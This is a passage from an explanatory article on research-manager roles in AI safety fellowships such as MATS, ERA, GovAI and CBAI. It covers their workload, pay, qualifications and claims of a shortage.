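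Filan calculates that if a research manager works with about six scholars and each gets 18% more done, the total gain is 108% of one scholar's work. Hiring a research manager would then be like adding an average scholar to the program, without needing any more of a mentor's time. He adds that this depends on taking the numbers at face value, which he considers "plausible but not obvious".

The average is the right measure here because the aim is to estimate a total, but it is sensitive to a few very high answers. In a comment on the post, one former mentee said their research manager had improved their productivity and future outcomes by more than 100%. Among six scholars, one such answer would bring the average to about 17% even if the other five reported no benefit.

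The winter survey gives lower results. Its average of 14% adds up to 84% of one scholar across six scholars. The same people's estimates of productive hours total 126 for six scholars, less than a third of one scholar's 400-hour term. Filan's conclusion therefore depends on research managers improving what scholars work on, as well as how many hours they work.

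## Research managers at MATS and elsewhere

Research management is now a full-time career at MATS. MATS's *Research Manager* (2026), an advertisement for jobs starting in January 2027, offers $130,000 to $180,000 a year in Berkeley and £85,000 to £130,000 in London. The bottom of the Berkeley range is over $62 an hour, while a Scholar Support Specialist in 2023 could earn at most $60 an hour, on a contract of about three months.

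### A manager's week

Cameron Holmes joined MATS in London as a research manager at the start of 2025 and worked mainly with scholars in the Extension Phase. In *About my Job*, Holmes describes a weekly meeting of about 30 minutes with each scholar, followed by about an hour of other work, though the amount varies a lot by week. In the meeting they talk about how the scholar is feeling and how the project is going, plan experiments, look for weaknesses in proposals and set goals for the next week. They also work out what the scholar is unsure about and needs to ask the mentor.

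Afterwards, the manager comments on drafts, sorts out problems with expenses or computing power, and helps with applications for grants, jobs or PhDs. The manager also turns the meeting notes into an update for the mentor, leaving out anything sensitive. Some scholars want much less, and for them research management may be little more than a weekly progress check.

Most of this work is similar to what a Specialist did in 2023. Goal-setting, career advice, "productivity debugging" and preparation for mentor meetings all come from Scholar Support, and looking for weaknesses in a proposal is much like builder/breaker. The new duties mostly come from working with the mentor and the whole research team as well as the scholar. MATS expects managers to lead research meetings, coordinate collaborators and see projects through to completion. Some have become co-authors of the papers they supported.

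MATS can also now provide some of the technical help that Scholar Support lacked. It now looks for research managers with expertise in theory, engineering, management or communication, and the engineers among them can help scholars with their code.

At an hour and a half per scholar, a manager with six scholars would spend nine hours a week on them directly. Much of the remaining time goes to mentors and to MATS itself. Holmes ran events, drafted internal policies, looked for office space and set up a catering system. Holmes often found these projects less rewarding than working with scholars, but thought some of them might have done more good.

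In MATS's recruitment post, Avery Griffin, a former manager and, before that, a MATS participant, describes having to find out in a 30-minute conversation how a scholar was doing, including "what they're thinking about that they aren't necessarily telling you". A good Specialist needed this skill too, but didn't then write an update for the mentor.

### Managers of managers

MATS has added a layer of management above research managers. MATS's *Senior Research Manager* (2025) describes someone who leads a team of three or four research managers and may also have scholars of their own. Each team supports roughly 20 to 64 scholars.

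If four managers share the work equally, each has between five and 16 scholars. Daniel Filan's estimate of a manager's value assumed six. With 16 scholars, the meetings and follow-up that Holmes describes would take 24 hours a week, which is possible in a full-time job but leaves much less time for mentors and internal projects.

Senior managers meet with each of their managers every week to discuss scholars' progress. They also meet weekly with the Research Director or London Director and tell them about scholars and projects at risk. Conflicts and concerns about community health go to the Community Lead.

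News of a struggling scholar can therefore reach MATS's directors as well as the mentor. Specialists needed a scholar's permission before taking a concern to the executive team. MATS lists no such condition for senior managers, though they may well ask for permission anyway. Holmes ran weekly sessions in which the London managers discussed difficult situations using anonymous examples.

### Do research managers need to be researchers?

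MATS staff have given different answers about what a research manager needs. Holmes thinks a deep technical understanding of a scholar's work "isn't always necessary". A manager can discuss the work in the abstract, as "The Project With Alice", and still help by asking about priorities, the collaboration with Alice and whatever the scholar is unsure of. Another MATS research manager, who doesn't enjoy doing research, thinks the most important quality is wanting to help people, and that a newcomer can learn about AI safety and project management on the job.

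MATS is stricter in its recruitment post, where it calls for relevant knowledge and research experience and rules out someone who is friendly and supportive but has no technical background. In the 2026 advertisement, MATS is more flexible, asking for two to five years' experience in some combination of fields, which can include project management, mentoring and policy work. A social science degree is enough, and a PhD is only "desirable".

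In the winter of 2023-24, 40% of mentors with a research manager, or about six people, suggested that research managers have more research experience. Every mentor who answered also wanted to keep having a research manager, so these mentors presumably valued the support and wanted it improved.

The people receiving the help also disagree about how much a manager's knowledge of the subject matters. ERA, which originally stood for Existential Risk Alliance, runs a research fellowship in Cambridge, England. Räuker and Futerman (2023) surveyed its fellows for the series *Insights of an ERA*. Some said that their manager's knowledge of the subject had profoundly shaped their project, while others needed it less. The need seemed to depend on the project and the mentor. Some fellows also thought the managers were too junior.

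Part of the disagreement goes away if you separate knowledge of a topic from experience of doing research. The Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (CBAI), a nonprofit in Massachusetts, draws roughly this distinction. In *Research Manager, AI Safety*, CBAI asks for people who have done substantial analytical work themselves and can tell a solid research plan from a "hand-wavy" one, even outside their expertise. The coach in the earlier example who asked whether 400 test questions were enough had to know about statistical noise, but not much about language models.

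This kind of experience seems harder to do without. Holmes warns that a manager who gives too much support and too little criticism early on can let a scholar run uninformative experiments. But a manager has to recognize that an experiment is uninformative before objecting to it. A mentor might catch the mistake instead, so the manager's judgment matters most when the mentor has little time, as often happens in the extension.

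In an online discussion in late 2025, a harsher critic said that MATS's biggest problem was roughly that almost nobody on its staff was a great researcher, or even tried to do the kind of work the program was meant to cultivate. The critic thought this made the program much harder to steer. The critic also believed that the typical scholar had been getting worse for several cohorts, and that by the end of the program half of scholars couldn't really explain why AI might threaten human existence.

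MATS's reply was mostly about its scholars. MATS said that measures of their technical ability had risen and that it had become much more selective, accepting 4.3% of applicants in summer 2025 compared with 33% in summer 2022. It added that many mentors cared more about whether scholars could carry out research than about their knowledge of strategy. The critic answered that a falling acceptance rate proves little if the additional applicants mainly want a prestigious job. Neither argument settles whether having better researchers on staff would improve how MATS is directed.

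The criticism wasn't about weekly check-ins, so it would be unfair to use it as evidence that research managers are bad at them. But managers also help steer the program. Filan helped run mentor selection, and MATS invites managers to contribute to strategy discussions. Research experience may matter more for those tasks than for helping a scholar plan the week.

### Research managers in other fellowships

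Several other fellowships now have research managers, and the job is usually similar: they meet regularly with fellows, help them with planning and careers, and stay in contact with a mentor who remains responsible for the substance of the research. The roles differ most in how many fellows each manager has and whether the manager helps choose them.

| Program | Fellows per manager | Individual meetings | Part in choosing fellows |
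|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | about 6 | weekly | – |
| ERA | up to 15 | weekly in 2023 | reviews applications |
| GovAI, London | 10–15 | weekly | grades applications, interviews, recommends |
| GovAI, Washington | about 10 | weekly | grades applications, interviews, recommends |
| CBAI | – | "frequent" | reviews applications, interviews |

ERA had research managers in its 2023 fellowship, the same year as MATS's pilot with Perez. Räuker and Futerman don't mention MATS. They draw on *Managing to Change the World*, a management book, and say that ERA originally called the job "Cause Area Lead". MATS therefore didn't invent the combination of a mentor and a separate manager who checks in every week, and ERA may well have arrived at it independently.

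Räuker and Futerman also give the most detailed account of the time involved. ERA's managers spent an hour a week meeting with each fellow and half an hour preparing. Feedback on drafts, longer conversations about ideas, chance encounters in the office and Slack messages took up to three more hours per fellow, depending on the person. Some fellows got the most out of the informal conversations, which a remote manager can't easily provide.

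The workload may have grown since then. ERA's *AI Research Managers*, a 2025 advertisement, describes managers who oversee up to 15 projects, match fellows with mentors and might mentor some fellows directly. At 2023 rates, 15 fellows would need at least 22 hours a week for meetings and preparation alone.

GovAI, an AI policy think tank, gives its research managers a large part in evaluating applicants. According to GovAI's *Research Manager (UK Fellowships)*, they grade applications, conduct interviews and recommend whom to admit. They then coach 10 to 15 of those admitted. Supervisors are mainly responsible for feedback on the work, but managers also comment on research plans and drafts. *DC Research Manager (Talent Development Team)* describes much the same job in Washington, though GovAI asks candidates for that role to be broadly familiar with American policy.

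Choosing fellows doesn't conflict much with supporting them later, since an applicant hasn't yet confided in the manager. GovAI's managers may also recommend candidates to outside employers on request, which is more awkward. A fellow who has told the manager about months of procrastination might reasonably wonder whether it will affect a recommendation. Kidd's air gap was supposed to solve this problem, although a manager who knows a fellow well can also write a much better recommendation.

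CBAI divides the job into 70% research management and 30% work on the program, such as planning workshops and reading groups. Managers help fellows debug their research, find literature and develop their methods, but mentors and fellows set the direction. Maite suggests in *CBAI is hiring Research Managers* that the job could suit someone coming from teaching, research coordination or program management.

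Some of CBAI's wording is close to MATS's. Both organisations look for people aligned with their mission and familiar with "AGI safety and catastrophic AI risk" (the wording differs by one "s"), and both say managers may become co-authors. One organisation may have used the other's advertisement as a template. That would be weak evidence that CBAI borrowed the research manager model, which it doesn't credit to MATS.

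Pivotal Research runs a nine-week fellowship in London for about 25 people. Its research managers help fellows every week with project scoping, obstacles and career plans. Pivotal has also written a guide to research management. A MATS research manager recommends it to people considering the job, so the documented influence in this case is Pivotal's on MATS staff.

Constellation, which runs the Astra fellowship in Berkeley, gives fellows one weekly meeting with a research manager and another with a senior expert. At least one Astra stream has a separate "talent mobilization team" to help fellows move into full-time jobs, so research managers there may do less career coaching than at MATS. LASR Labs in London puts participants in teams of three or four under a supervisor and promises them "support and management". Its staff may do similar work to research managers under another title.

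The title can also refer to a quite different job. The AI Security Institute, part of the British government, advertised for a research manager on its alignment team. The advertisement, *Research Manager* (2025), describes a line manager for mathematicians and machine learning scientists who are permanent members of the team. The manager recruits people, often world experts in their field, and needs a strong understanding of large language models. This manager has to exercise more technical judgment than a fellowship's research manager, who can leave it to a mentor.

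Holmes left MATS to continue in research management at the Institute, which is the clearest link between the two organisations' roles. The move shows that the experience is useful elsewhere, but not that the Institute copied MATS's model. GovAI has also advertised for a research manager to support its own researchers. This role is separate from its fellowship manager roles.

### Is there a shortage?

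The best-known statement that AI safety lacks research managers comes from Kidd, now Co-Executive Director of MATS. *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026), which the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours published after a conversation with him, calls the role a "substantial bottleneck". Few people combine some familiarity with safety research, strong interpersonal skills and management experience, and those who care about AI safety tend to want to do research themselves. The article adds that a good research manager often doesn't need to be a great researcher, and suggests that project managers and executive coaches could do the job well.

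Kidd is well placed to know because MATS hires for this role, but he also has an interest in attracting more applicants. 80,000 Hours says his views fit with what it hears from other leaders, but doesn't name them. *What makes for good research managers, mentors, and leaders* later repeats the claim from 80,000 Hours, and *Why AI safety researchers should consider a contract* (2026) repeats it from Kidd. The three publications therefore provide little evidence beyond Kidd's informed opinion, and none gives the number of vacancies or qualified applicants.

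Employers' actions are somewhat better evidence. CBAI offers $5,000 to anyone who refers a candidate it hires. GovAI will consider promising applicants for a more junior version of the role if they aren't ready for the full one. MATS now hires on a rolling basis for future cohorts. These practices are consistent with a shortage, though growing organisations often do the same when they just want more candidates to choose from.

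Many people want to enter the field. GovAI's fellowships alone draw nearly 20,000 applications a year for around 100 places. If research managers really are scarce, some of those applicants could presumably learn to do the job, provided they wanted it.

*Why AI safety researchers should consider a contract* presents research management as a step in a research career. Its author managed six groups in MARS, another research program, in the winter of 2025-26. The post suggests that people who have done some safety research but don't yet have a permanent position spend about three months managing five groups, each with a mentor and three or four mentees. They would see five styles of mentoring at once, whereas working on five projects as a researcher would take more than a year. They would also meet five mentors and 15 to 20 mentees, who could later provide references or introductions.

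The author admits that the comparison is deliberately unfair to doing research. A manager's own projects may lose momentum, and looking after other people can be emotionally taxing. Someone without a first-author paper should probably write one first.

The argument is fairly convincing for a researcher with a paper or two, but it is less clear that short contracts are good for the fellowships. A new manager with five groups could have 20 people to manage, more than three times the number Filan assumed at MATS. If most of these managers went back to research, as the post predicts, the programs would have to keep training new ones. Some of ERA's fellows already thought their managers were too junior.
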